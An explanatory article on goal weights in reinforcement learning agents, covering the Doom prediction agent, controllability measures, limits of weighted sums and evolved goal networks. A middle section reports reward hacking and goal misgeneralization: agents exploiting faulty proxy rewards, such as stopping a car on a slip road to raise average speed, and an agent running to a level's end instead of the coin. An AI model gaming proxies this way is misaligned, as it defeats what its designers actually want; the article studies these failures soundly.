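# Learned goal specifications and whether agents stay aligned with designer intent

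## Goals written as weights on predicted measurements

A goal specification is the part of an artificial agent's design that determines which outcomes count as better than others. Engineers can write it themselves, or a training process can produce it, in which case it is a learned goal specification. Either kind can differ from designer intent, which is what the agent's builders want it to bring about, whether or not they have written it down correctly. Research on learned goals largely concerns how these differences arise and how they affect the agent's behavior.

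The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the terms. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a new situation and a single number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever earns the largest total reward over time, so the goal is expressed only through the reward.

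One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. These rewards reflect a judgement that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good, and the policy learns that trade-off during training. If the owner later decides that rescues are a far bigger nuisance, changing the 3 to a 30 won't affect the robot's policy until it is trained again.

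### Keeping the measurements apart

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, built an agent for the shooting game Doom that keeps these quantities separate. A measurement is a number the agent can read about its situation, such as its health, its ammunition or the monsters it has killed. A predictor, which is a neural network that learns from the agent's own play, estimates how each available action will change each measurement over the next few seconds. The goal is then a list of numbers, one per measurement, called the goal weights or goal vector. The agent multiplies each predicted change by its weight, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

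score = (ammunition weight × predicted change in ammunition) + (health weight × predicted change in health) + (kills weight × predicted change in kills)

The goal is a weighted sum of predicted measurements, also called a linear scalarization. A predicted increase in a measurement counts in an action's favour if the measurement's weight is positive and against the action if the weight is negative. A measurement with a weight of zero doesn't affect the decision.

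An ordinary reward is the special case in which the reward itself is the only measurement. Conversely, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted sum can always be rewritten as one ordinary reward, so if the weights never change, separate measurements don't widen the range of goals an agent can have. They are useful when someone wants to change the weights or see why the agent did something. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a robot that smashes a vase. With a single reward, its owner can learn at most that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and could then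 decide whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong.

### Two actions, three sets of weights

Suppose the Doom agent can take one of two actions. The predictor estimates that action A will bring 2 more ammunition, 2 more health and 1 more kill, or (2, 2, 1). It estimates that action B will bring 1 more ammunition, 3 less health and 2 more kills, or (1, −3, 2). The weights below, in the same order as these measurements, define three of the goals that Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested: general fighting, kills alone, and pacifism.

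| Goal weights | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1 | A |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | B |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 3 − 2 = −4 | A |

The predictions are the same in every row, so changing the weights is enough to switch the choice from A to B and back, without any retraining. Even a small change can be enough. With the ammunition weight at 0.5 and the kills weight at 1, the agent chooses B as soon as the health weight drops below 0.1. Multiplying all three weights by ten doesn't change the choice, because only their proportions affect it.

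What a weight means also depends on the units of the measurement. Dosovitskiy and Koltun divided ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30 before weighting them, and left kills as they were. Their weights of (0.5, 0.5, 1) seem to make health count half as much as kills, but in the game's own units one extra kill offsets the loss of 60 points of health or 15 units of ammunition. Someone who read only the weights could badly misjudge how reckless the agent would be.

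The example also simplifies by holding the predictions fixed while the weights change. In the Doom agent, the predictor receives the weights as an input. This makes sense because the agent's health three seconds from now depends on what it does until then. An agent that takes goal weights as an input during training and changes its behaviour with them is called a weight-conditioned agent.

Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Ellefsen and Torresen (2019), in *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, imagine a car with a very high weight on the distance to the nearest pedestrian and a lower one on speed, so that it drives efficiently but only when the people around it are safe. The weights do not strictly guarantee that condition, because a large enough gain in speed always outweighs a small enough loss of distance. *Scalar reward is not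 enough* (2021) makes the general point that a single number cannot faithfully represent a strict order of priority, in which one objective always comes before another.

Weighted sums can also misjudge harm that grows out of proportion to the measurement. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact, so a series of light knocks is less dangerous than one hard crash with the same total force, but a weighted total of the forces would treat them alike. A designer can fix this by adding injury risk per impact as a separate measurement and weighting that. This fix fails when harm grows out of proportion to the accumulated total, as with some toxic exposures, because the method allows only weighted sums of the totals.

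### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set the weights is for a person to write them down. The person can also write a rule, as Ellefsen and Torresen did for one of their comparison agents, which switched to weights of (0, 1, −1) whenever its health fell below half. Either way, the designer has to know the right trade-off and foresee what behaviour the weights will produce. Foreseeing the behaviour is harder than it looks. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the weight on electricity output in a power system need not double the electricity, since the relation between weights and outcomes may be far from proportional. In practice, engineers guess the weights, train the agent, watch it and adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable, without ever seeing most of the alternatives. Hayes and colleagues also object that the engineer then has to guess the preferences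 of whoever should be deciding, such as the government in charge of a reservoir.

Designers can instead have the weights optimised against an outer score, a single number for how well a whole episode went. Ellefsen and Torresen used a small goal network, a learned function that reads the current measurements and outputs the goal weights. An evolutionary search kept the networks whose agents scored best. The score was the number of kills, and in a harder version of the game they subtracted 100 if the agent died. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained a comparable network by reinforcement learning with long-term survival as the score. Nobody in these projects had to work out how much ammunition is worth to an agent with little health left, but they still had to write a score that ranks whole episodes correctly. This brings back part of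 the old trade-off, because the 100-point penalty is also a hand-written weight, and it makes one death cancel out a hundred kills.

The outer score helps when some of the measurements are only means to an end. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a slight reward on an intermediate goal makes the best-scoring policy stay there and abandon the final one. Ammunition is also a means to an end, so a designer who sets its weight by hand risks an agent that hoards it. An outer score can instead reward the final goal alone and leave the search to find how much ammunition is worth along the way. The value it finds is fitted to the conditions in which the search ran.

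The remaining source of weights is people's judgements. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* proposes fitting the weights to a dataset of human preferences by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here looks for weights under which preferred options tend to score higher than rejected ones. The designer then has to supply comparisons instead of numbers, and these must come from the right people and cover the right cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) cautions that such feedback can be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

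Even perfect feedback may reveal little about the intended goal. Suppose a person prefers action A to action B in the example above. The two predictions differ by (1, 5, −1), so this preference shows only that the ammunition weight plus five times the health weight exceeds the kills weight. Both the fighting goal (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the pacifist goal (1, 1, −1) meet this condition, although the first favours killing and the second penalises it. More comparisons of the same sort would not distinguish the two goals, but a case on which they disagree would, such as an action whose only effect is one more kill.

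### Four places where intent can go missing

When an agent of this design does something its designers did not want, the cause may be the measurements, the weights, how the agent responds to its weights, or how its learning carries over to new conditions. Each cause needs a different fix, and the agent's behaviour alone often does not show which fix is needed.

The measurements may leave out something the designers care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks and checked the results against the true reward. In an epidemic simulation, one faulty reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before the public could see much sign of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions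 low but would be hard to defend politically. Changing the weights can't fix this, because none of the measurements covers political cost. In a traffic simulation, average speed stood in for commuting time. Larger networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that nobody on the main road had to slow down for it, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

A reward can also weight the right measurements wrongly. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting, as when a traffic reward penalises lane changes too lightly. They report that the true reward fell in only one of four misweighted cases, compared with four of the five cases where the reward measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. That suggests missing measurements do more damage than imprecise weights, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a rate. Misweighting can still lower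 the true reward, as it did after long enough training in an Atari game whose proxy put too little weight on smooth movement.

Both faults are forms of reward misspecification, in which the written goal or reward differs from what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a usable test: a reward is misspecified if it ranks the options in a different order from the true objective. If the designers want (0.5, 0.5, 1) but write (0, 0, 1), A and B swap places in the ranking, so the goal is misspecified. If they write (5, 5, 10), every score is ten times too high but the order stays the same, so the error does no harm. The test also applies to an outer score.

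An agent can also fail to follow good weights. Controllability is the degree to which raising the weight on an objective makes the agent achieve more of it. It can be poor because the predictor is wrong about what actions do, or because the agent never learned the behaviour that the weights require. Liu and colleagues analyse the second case mathematically in a simplified setting where a goal network chooses weights for an agent that has finished training. They derive an upper bound on how far the pair can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound depends on how closely the agent's existing behaviours can match that policy, because the goal network can only select among those behaviours.

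The last problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it later meets. Often the agent just becomes incompetent. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and stresses that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward was correct throughout. The unintended goal is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*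 (2025) therefore defines the dangerous kind of shift as a move from situations that rarely distinguish the two goals to situations that mostly do. The earlier preference for A over B was ambiguous in the same way, because it fit both a fighter and a pacifist.

Splitting the agent into weights and a predictor helps only partly here. Weights fixed by hand cannot drift, while in an unfamiliar situation a goal network may output weights that were never scored in training. But the predictor can cause the same failure. If every coin in training lay at the far right of the level, the predictor could learn that running right raises the coin count. An agent with the right weight on coins would then run past a coin placed elsewhere, and inspecting its weights would not reveal the problem.

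A better predictor does not always solve the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that improving the part of an agent that predicts outcomes can make matters worse if the part that evaluates them has a systematic bias, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Pan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulations, where larger networks tended to score higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one, sometimes with a sudden drop in the true reward at a particular size.

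## Whether one trained agent follows different goal weights

Separating the goal weights from the predictor is useful only if changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour as intended. Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this with their Doom agent, which uses their Direct Future Prediction method. They trained three versions of the agent on different ranges of goals, then gave all three the same five goals. One version adapted fairly well, while another usually died as soon as its goal differed from the one it had trained on.

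### How the Doom agent learns to predict

The agent's neural network has three inputs: a greyscale image of the player's view, the current measurements (ammunition, health and kill count), and the goal weights. A separate module processes each input, and the network combines the results into one representation. It uses this to predict how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A step lasts 114 milliseconds, so the furthest prediction is for 3.66 seconds ahead.

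The network makes these predictions separately for each action. The agent has eight controls, such as moving forward, turning left and shooting, and can combine them freely, which gives 256 actions. Many of these have nearly the same effect over a few seconds. One part of the network therefore predicts the average change over all actions, and another predicts how each action differs from that average. When Dosovitskiy and Koltun removed this split, average kills fell from 22.6 to 16.5 in a version of the game with varied wall textures.

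As it plays, the agent records what it saw, which action it took, which goal it had and how the measurements then changed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error over these records:

loss = sum of (predicted change − actual change)², over all measurements and time offsets

Nobody has to label an action as good or bad. Over about 51 million steps, the agent goes from acting randomly to increasingly acting on its own predictions.

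The weighted sum that decides the action uses only the predictions for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A kill within the first 8 steps appears in all three predictions, so it counts twice as much as a kill between steps 17 and 32, which appears only in the last. A kill after step 32 does not count, although an episode can last 525 steps, or one minute.

### Swapping the goal after training

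The test maze contains health kits, ammunition and monsters that attack the agent. One version of the agent trained with fixed weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. The other two trained with new random weights in every episode, one with weights between 0 and 1 and the other with weights between −1 and 1. The table shows the average ammunition, health and kills at the end of an episode. Health can be negative because the final hit can take it below zero.

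| Goal given in the test | Trained on goals from −1 to 1 | Trained on goals from 0 to 1 | Trained on fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fighting (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 49.3 / 94.3 / 28.9 | 92.3 / 96.9 / 31.5 | 83.4 / 97.0 / 33.6 |
| Kills alone (0, 0, 1) | 21.8 / 70.9 / 24.6 | 4.3 / 30.0 / 20.6 | 0.3 / −3.7 / 11.5 |
| Pacifism (1, 1, −1) | 89.4 / 83.6 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 4.4 / 0.2 | 28.6 / −2.0 / 0.0 |
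| Drain ammunition (−1, 0, 0) | 0.9 / −8.6 / 1.7 | 1.9 / −7.5 / 1.2 | 1.0 / −8.3 / 1.7 |
| Health alone (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 / 69.6 / 7.9 | 9.0 / 77.8 / 6.6 | 0.7 / 2.7 / 2.6 |

With the pacifist weights, the fixed-goal agent killed nothing but ended with an average health of −2.0, so it usually died. The agent trained on goals from −1 to 1 also killed nothing but ended with 83.6 health and plenty of ammunition. With all the weight on health, the fixed-goal agent ended with 2.7 health, compared with 69.6 for the agent with the widest training range.

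The fixed-goal agent can fail like this even though it computes the weighted sum correctly. Its goal input never changed during training, so the network could not learn what a different input meant. All its experience also came from one style of play. Either limitation could have made its predictions wrong under a new goal, and the experiment does not separate the two.

The agent trained on goal weights from 0 to 1 shows that varied training goals help mainly within the range they cover. It did best of the three at preserving health, a goal inside its range. Its health fell to 4.4 under the pacifist goal, which includes a negative weight it had never encountered.

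The ammunition-draining goal is weak evidence that the three agents follow their weights, even though all three appear to succeed at it, because the fixed-goal agent ran out of ammunition under most unfamiliar goals. That agent ended with 1.0 ammunition when its goal was to get rid of it and 0.7 when its goal was health.

On the general fighting goal, the agents trained on random goals did modestly worse than the agent trained only on that goal, with 31.5 and 28.9 kills against 33.6. Dosovitskiy and Koltun conclude that an agent can do nearly as well without knowing its eventual goal during training, which seems fair for this game.

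The agents also need predictions that are accurate in their surroundings. An agent trained in the plain maze made 33.6 kills there but only 3.9 in mazes with unfamiliar wall textures. Training on 90 differently textured mazes raised the result to 22.6 kills in ten mazes not used in training. The goal weights and the rules of the game had not changed, so the first agent's drop in kills must have come from what it had learned about the images.

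### Asking for kills produced fewer kills

The agents could partly follow a goal that valued only kills, but the most surprising result in the table is that all three made more kills when the goal also valued supplies. A designer who cares only about kills would naturally write (0, 0, 1). The agent trained on goals from −1 to 1 made 24.6 kills with those weights and 28.9 with (0.5, 0.5, 1). The gaps were larger for the other two agents.

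Health behaved the same way. The agent with the widest training range ended with 69.6 health when all the weight was on health, but with 94.3 under the fighting weights, which put only a quarter of the total on health.

The short horizon probably explains much of this. Ammunition picked up now may make a kill possible twenty seconds later, but the predictor covers less than four seconds, so under (0, 0, 1) a detour to collect ammunition usually adds nothing to the score. A weight on ammunition makes up for this because the agent then collects it without having to predict the later kill. Similarly, killing a monster now can prevent injuries beyond the horizon, so a weight on kills may help to preserve health.

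This explanation is an inference. The agents had less practice with weights close to the goal (0, 0, 1) because it lies at the edge of the training range, and that could explain the result instead. Dosovitskiy and Koltun give no error margins for the table, although the health gap of about 25 points is large.

Their separate test of the predictor leaves a similar question open. In the mazes with varied textures, an agent that predicted all three measurements made 22.6 kills, while one that predicted only kills made 10.3. They take this as evidence that richer feedback improves learning, which is plausible. But an agent that predicts only kills cannot weight health or ammunition, so the comparison changes the goal as well as the feedback.

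A designer can thus use goal weights to specify what they want or to get the agent to produce it, and these two uses can conflict. If an agent could predict the whole episode perfectly and choose the best course, (0, 0, 1) would serve both uses, since no other weights could produce more kills. The actual agent gets more kills with (0.5, 0.5, 1), even though (0, 0, 1) correctly specifies the designer's aim.

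A designer therefore has to judge weights by what the agent does with them, not just by whether they describe the intended goal. Someone reading (0.5, 0.5, 1) would reasonably conclude that the designer valued health for its own sake, when the designer might only have wanted kills. A search over an outer score evaluates weights by the agent's behavior automatically, as with Ellefsen and Torresen's evolved goal network.

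### Measuring controllability

Five goals are too few to establish how reliably an agent responds to its weights. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested weight-conditioned agents on 30 evenly spaced sets of weights in each of three games in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define controllability as the degree to which changing the weights produces the desired changes in behaviour. For weighted sums, this means that the agent should achieve more of an objective as its weight rises.

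They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation. For one objective, they rank the 30 weights from lowest to highest, rank the 30 resulting returns (the total reward for that objective, with later rewards counting less), and compare the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the orders match exactly, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. For example, if weights of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 produced returns of 10, 30, 20 and 40, the correlation would be 0.8, because only the middle two returns are out of order.

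The games were Tetris, a version of Snake in which many snakes compete, and a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each game had three objectives. During training, the weights were never negative and always added up to one.

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
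| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating the remains of other snakes | −0.66 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

The Tetris agent followed all three weights fairly well. In one demonstration, de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a game, and the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, without any retraining. The Snake agent responded strongly to the weight on collisions, but it ate fewer remains as the weight on remains rose, and the correlation for food was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the MOBA, the weight on towers had no detectable effect.

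De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest faulty rewards, training problems or the structure of the games as possible causes, but do not determine which applies. In Snake, they suspect the rewards. A collision subtracts 1 point, while a piece of food adds 0.1 and a piece of another snake's remains adds 0.01. Even with a weight of 0.9 on remains and 0.1 on collisions, one collision cancels out the reward from about eleven pieces of remains.

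That alone could explain a weak response, but not a reversed one. Because the weights add up to one, raising the weight on remains lowers the weights on avoiding collisions and eating food. The agent may lose more remains by playing worse than it gains from the higher weight. If so, Snake has the same problem as Doom, where an agent got less of an objective when its goal left out the means of achieving it.

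Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an agent whose return rose steadily from only 10.00 to 10.03 as the weight went from 0 to 1 could still have a correlation of 1. It can also hide a reversal at one end of the range. For the Doom agent trained on goals from −1 to 1, the correlation between the kills weight and actual kills is about 0.87 across the five test goals, after each goal is scaled so that the sizes of its weights add up to one. Yet the agent made fewer kills at the highest scaled weight than at the one below it. A designer who needs a particular setting to work should therefore look at the individual results as well.

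### Why an agent that ignores its weights can score higher

Researchers more often report hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes an agent's results cover. With two objectives, each result and a fixed reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Suppose the reference point is (0, 0). An agent that ignores its weights and always achieves (8, 8) has a hypervolume of 64. An agent that follows its weights and achieves (9, 1), (5, 5) or (1, 9), depending on the weights, has a hypervolume of 33. If its responses were backwards, so that it gave (1, 9) when someone asked for (9, 1), its hypervolume would still be 33, because the calculation does not use the weights.

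De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared the weight-conditioned agents with ordinary single-reward agents that had no weight input. The weight-conditioned agent had a lower hypervolume than the ordinary agent in the MOBA (0.37 against 1.33) and in Snake (1.02 against 1.17), but a higher one in Tetris (0.43 against 0.13).

Expected utility, another common measure, does take account of the weights. It finds the best score in the agent's collection of results for each set of weights, then averages these scores. But the best result for one set of weights may have been produced under a different set, so an agent gets credit for outcomes that it could produce but doesn't produce when given the weights they suit best.

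Even with this advantage, the weight-conditioned agent scored 1.69 in the MOBA, while the ordinary agent scored 2.31. An uncontrollable agent can therefore be the better choice for someone who wants good overall results. In the invented example, (8, 8) beats (5, 5) for a user who cares equally about both objectives, and it loses to (9, 1) only when the weight on the first objective exceeds seven eighths. Controllability matters most when the designers expect to change their priorities or need to be able to reduce some behaviour after training, and hypervolume and expected utility do not show whether an agent allows this.

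### Outcomes that no fixed weights select

A perfectly trained agent would still be unable to give its users everything they might want through a weighted sum. Suppose it can bring about one of three outcomes on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the scores are:

- (1, 0) scores w₁
- (0, 1) scores w₂
- (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4 × (w₁ + w₂)

If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, the larger weight is at least half of w₁ + w₂, so one of the extreme outcomes always scores higher than the balanced one. With equal weights of 1, the extreme outcomes each score 1 and the balanced outcome scores 0.8. Negative weights on both objectives would select the balanced outcome, but only because both objectives would then count as harmful.

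A person who judges an outcome by its lower score would still rank the balanced outcome first, since 0.4 is better than 0. The balanced outcome is also on what Hayes and colleagues call the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option equals or beats on every objective. Weighted sums can select only the part of the front that lies on its convex hull, roughly its outward-bulging edge. In this example, the balanced outcome would need to score at least 0.5 on both objectives for any weights to select it.

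The agent could also toss a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). It would then average (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that such mixtures of policies can fill the gaps in the front. So if randomising is acceptable, the policies found with weighted sums are enough to build the rest of it.

Whether an agent should be judged on its average results depends on whether people experience the average or a single result. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day, and so cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment only once. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), ranked by the product of the two numbers. In a single episode, (4, 4) is best, because its product is 16 and the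 others' is 9. If only the average counts, an even mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is best, because it averages (5, 5), which has a product of 25. If the two numbers are instead combined as a weighted sum, no goal weights make (4, 4) the top choice in either case.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun's formulation allows goals other than weighted sums, such as the smaller of two predicted changes, although their experiments use only weighted sums. Such a goal would not fully solve the patient's problem, because training on squared error pushes the network towards predicting averages. An action that leads to (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half would get a prediction of (0.5, 0.5), and the agent would prefer that action to one that always leads to (0.4, 0.4). To avoid this, the predictor would have to estimate how outcomes vary, or predict the smaller of the two changes directly.

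Randomising also makes the weights harder to use as controls. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always chooses (1, 0), and with the weights reversed it always chooses (0, 1). At exactly equal weights, every mixture of the two has the same score, so the weights do not determine which mixture the agent will adopt. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that, with randomised policies, weighted sums can cover the whole front but may give users little control over which point they get. If an agent's behaviour stays the same as a weight changes, training has not necessarily failed, because even the best possible agent would respond in jumps here.

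Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each outcome falls short of the best achievable value on every objective. It multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight and chooses the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the three-outcome example, the best values are (1, 1). With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both extremes and 0.3 for the balanced outcome, so the balanced outcome wins. If the weights add up to one and the agent has to choose a single outcome, the balanced outcome wins whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

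Changing the formula doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn every solution the new formula can select. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. Weighted sums had trouble finding solutions on the inward-curving parts of the front. The Tchebycheff method found more solutions but still missed some, and both methods lost solutions they had found earlier in training.

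### Other ways to reuse one model

The Doom agent is one of several systems that reuse what they have learned when the goal changes. Dosovitskiy and Koltun consider it most similar to the approach in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), where Schaul, Horgan and colleagues train one network to estimate long-term reward from a situation and a goal. Unlike the Doom agent's predictions, this estimate is a single number, so it does not show which measurements contributed to it.

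Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the measurements separate but remove the goal from the predictor's inputs. A successor feature is the predicted future total of one measurement if the agent follows a particular policy, with later amounts counting less. For any set of goal weights, multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's value under that goal. For example, the successor features of a policy that collects a lot of food and little water can be used to calculate its value to a hungry agent and to a thirsty one.

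An agent of this kind stores several policies along with their successor features. When it gets new weights, it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the highest-scoring one, a procedure called generalized policy improvement. The result is at least as good as the best stored policy if the predictions are exact. It can be better than all of them because the agent can use different policies in different situations. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) treats the whole collection as one policy that depends on both the situation and the weights.

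Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the agent can do with new weights. The gap between its performance and the best possible is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (largest feature size × distance to the nearest trained weights + prediction error)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts. This supports the intuition that an agent should handle a goal well if it has trained on a similar one. But the guarantee is loose for long-term goals: with γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so the new weights must be very close to trained ones before it promises much.

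In practice the method did better than that suggests. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three kinds of object, whose values changed at random between −1 and 1 over 250 tasks. It earned more than twice as much reward as an agent using a rival method that also reused old policies. In another, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it also improved on the other 8, for which it had no specialised policy.

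Successor features have the same limit as other weighted sums. In principle, a designer can overcome this by adding features. Mertens and colleagues point out that with a separate feature for each state, weights can express any reward that depends only on the state. But the designer would then have to choose a weight for every state, which is hardly easier than writing the reward directly.

All these methods assume that suitable weights are available. Barreto and colleagues mention that an agent could compute them from its own observations before receiving any reward. For example, an agent running low on water could raise the weight on water by itself.

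## Goal weights evolved for new versions of the game

Ellefsen and Torresen let the Doom agent set its own goal weights while it played. They attached a small goal network to a predictor that Dosovitskiy and Koltun had already trained, and left the predictor unchanged. The network turns the agent's current ammunition, health and kill count into three weights. They then made the game harder and tested whether new weights alone could get good results from the old predictor. The new weights beat hand-written ones in both harder versions, but in one version the maze contained no ammunition and the network still gave ammunition a strong weight.

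### How the search produces a goal network

The predictor came from the training run with random goals between −1 and 1, so its training included negative weights as well as positive ones. The goal network's outputs stay within the same range. However, the goal stayed fixed throughout each training game, whereas the goal network can change the weights during a game.

A goal network is harder to train than a predictor because its output can't be checked against known answers. Nobody knows the correct weights for an agent with 12 bullets and 40 health, for example. Ellefsen and Torresen therefore used neuroevolution, which needs only a score for each network. In neuroevolution, a program creates a population of neural networks, tests each one on the task, discards the low scorers, makes randomly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats this for many generations.

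Their algorithm was NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which alters a network's structure as well as the strength of its connections. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) start from minimal networks and let mutations add nodes and connections. A new part often lowers a network's score at first, so NEAT groups similar networks into species to give new structures some time to improve before they compete with the whole population.

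Ellefsen and Torresen evolved a population of 50 goal networks for 100 generations. Each network controlled the agent for eight games, and the search used the network's average result as the outer score to decide whether to keep or discard it.

### Three versions of the game

The goal network's two main competitors were the fixed fighting goal of (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the hand-coded rule. The rule uses those same weights until health drops below half, then switches to (0, 1, −1) so that an injured agent looks for health and avoids fights.

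| Version | Conditions | Outer score | Result for the goal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Agent starts with 20 bullets | Kills | No significant difference |
| Hard | Monsters have twice the health; agent starts with 10% health and no ammunition | Kills, minus 100 for dying | Better than both competitors (p < 0.05) |
| No ammunition | Same as the hard version, but the maze contains no ammunition | Kills, minus 100 for dying | Better than both, and better than a fixed defensive goal (p < 0.01) |

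A p value below 0.05 means that a gap this large would appear less than one time in twenty if the methods were equally good.

In the original game, it didn't matter much how the weights balanced the three objectives, because the objectives hardly conflicted. The agent killed monsters so quickly that it took little damage, and it could pick up whatever supplies lay ahead while it attacked.

In the hard version, the fighting goal was too aggressive and often got the agent killed. The hand-coded rule did better, but still did worse than the goal network. One weakness of the rule in this version is that it initially places no value on ammunition, although the agent starts with none. Because the agent starts with 10% health, the rule begins with weights of (0, 1, −1), and ammunition gets no weight until the agent has recovered half its health.

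Without ammunition, the agent's task is to survive. The hand-coded rule again fits poorly, because it switches back to attacking as soon as health recovers, even though the agent cannot shoot. Ellefsen and Torresen therefore added a fixed defensive goal of (1, 1, −1), which they expected to be the best possible. To their surprise, the goal network beat it.

These results support the claim that new weights can adapt an old predictor to a harder game. They are weaker evidence that the weights need to change during play, because the fighting goal came from a game with no penalty for dying, while the search fitted the goal network to the new conditions and score. Searching for the best three fixed weights in the hard version would have separated the benefit of choosing better weights from the benefit of switching between them, but Ellefsen and Torresen report no such search. The version without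 ammunition comes closer to that test, since the defensive goal was a sensible fixed choice there and still did worse than the goal network.

They also average the results over 20 evaluations of each agent but don't state how many separate searches they ran. The p values may therefore reflect how reliably one evolved network plays, and another search could have produced a better or worse one.

### How much training the method saves

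Ellefsen and Torresen say a search takes 5,000 one-minute games, compared with about 95,000 to train the original agent, and they call their method an order of magnitude faster than learning a new strategy from scratch. The 95,000 is a reasonable estimate, since Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained for about 50 million steps and a full game lasts 525 steps.

The 5,000 is harder to accept. It is the number of networks evaluated, 50 in each of 100 generations, and the same paper says that each evaluation tests the agent eight times:

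50 networks × 100 generations × 8 games = 40,000 games

On that count, the original training takes about 2.4 times as many games as the search, instead of 19 times as many. Ellefsen and Torresen don't explain the difference. They may have counted evaluations as if each were a single game.

The comparison also leaves out the games used to train the predictor. With those included, the method saves games only when the predictor is reused. Adapting to three versions of the game would take 95,000 games for the predictor and 120,000 for three searches. The total of 215,000 is about a quarter less than the 285,000 needed to train three agents from scratch. With 5,000 games per search, the total would have been 110,000.

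Comparing the number of games played may understate how much computing time the search saves, because the search never adjusts the large predictor. But Ellefsen and Torresen did not train a new agent on the hard version, so we don't know whether the evolved weights came close to what full retraining would achieve.

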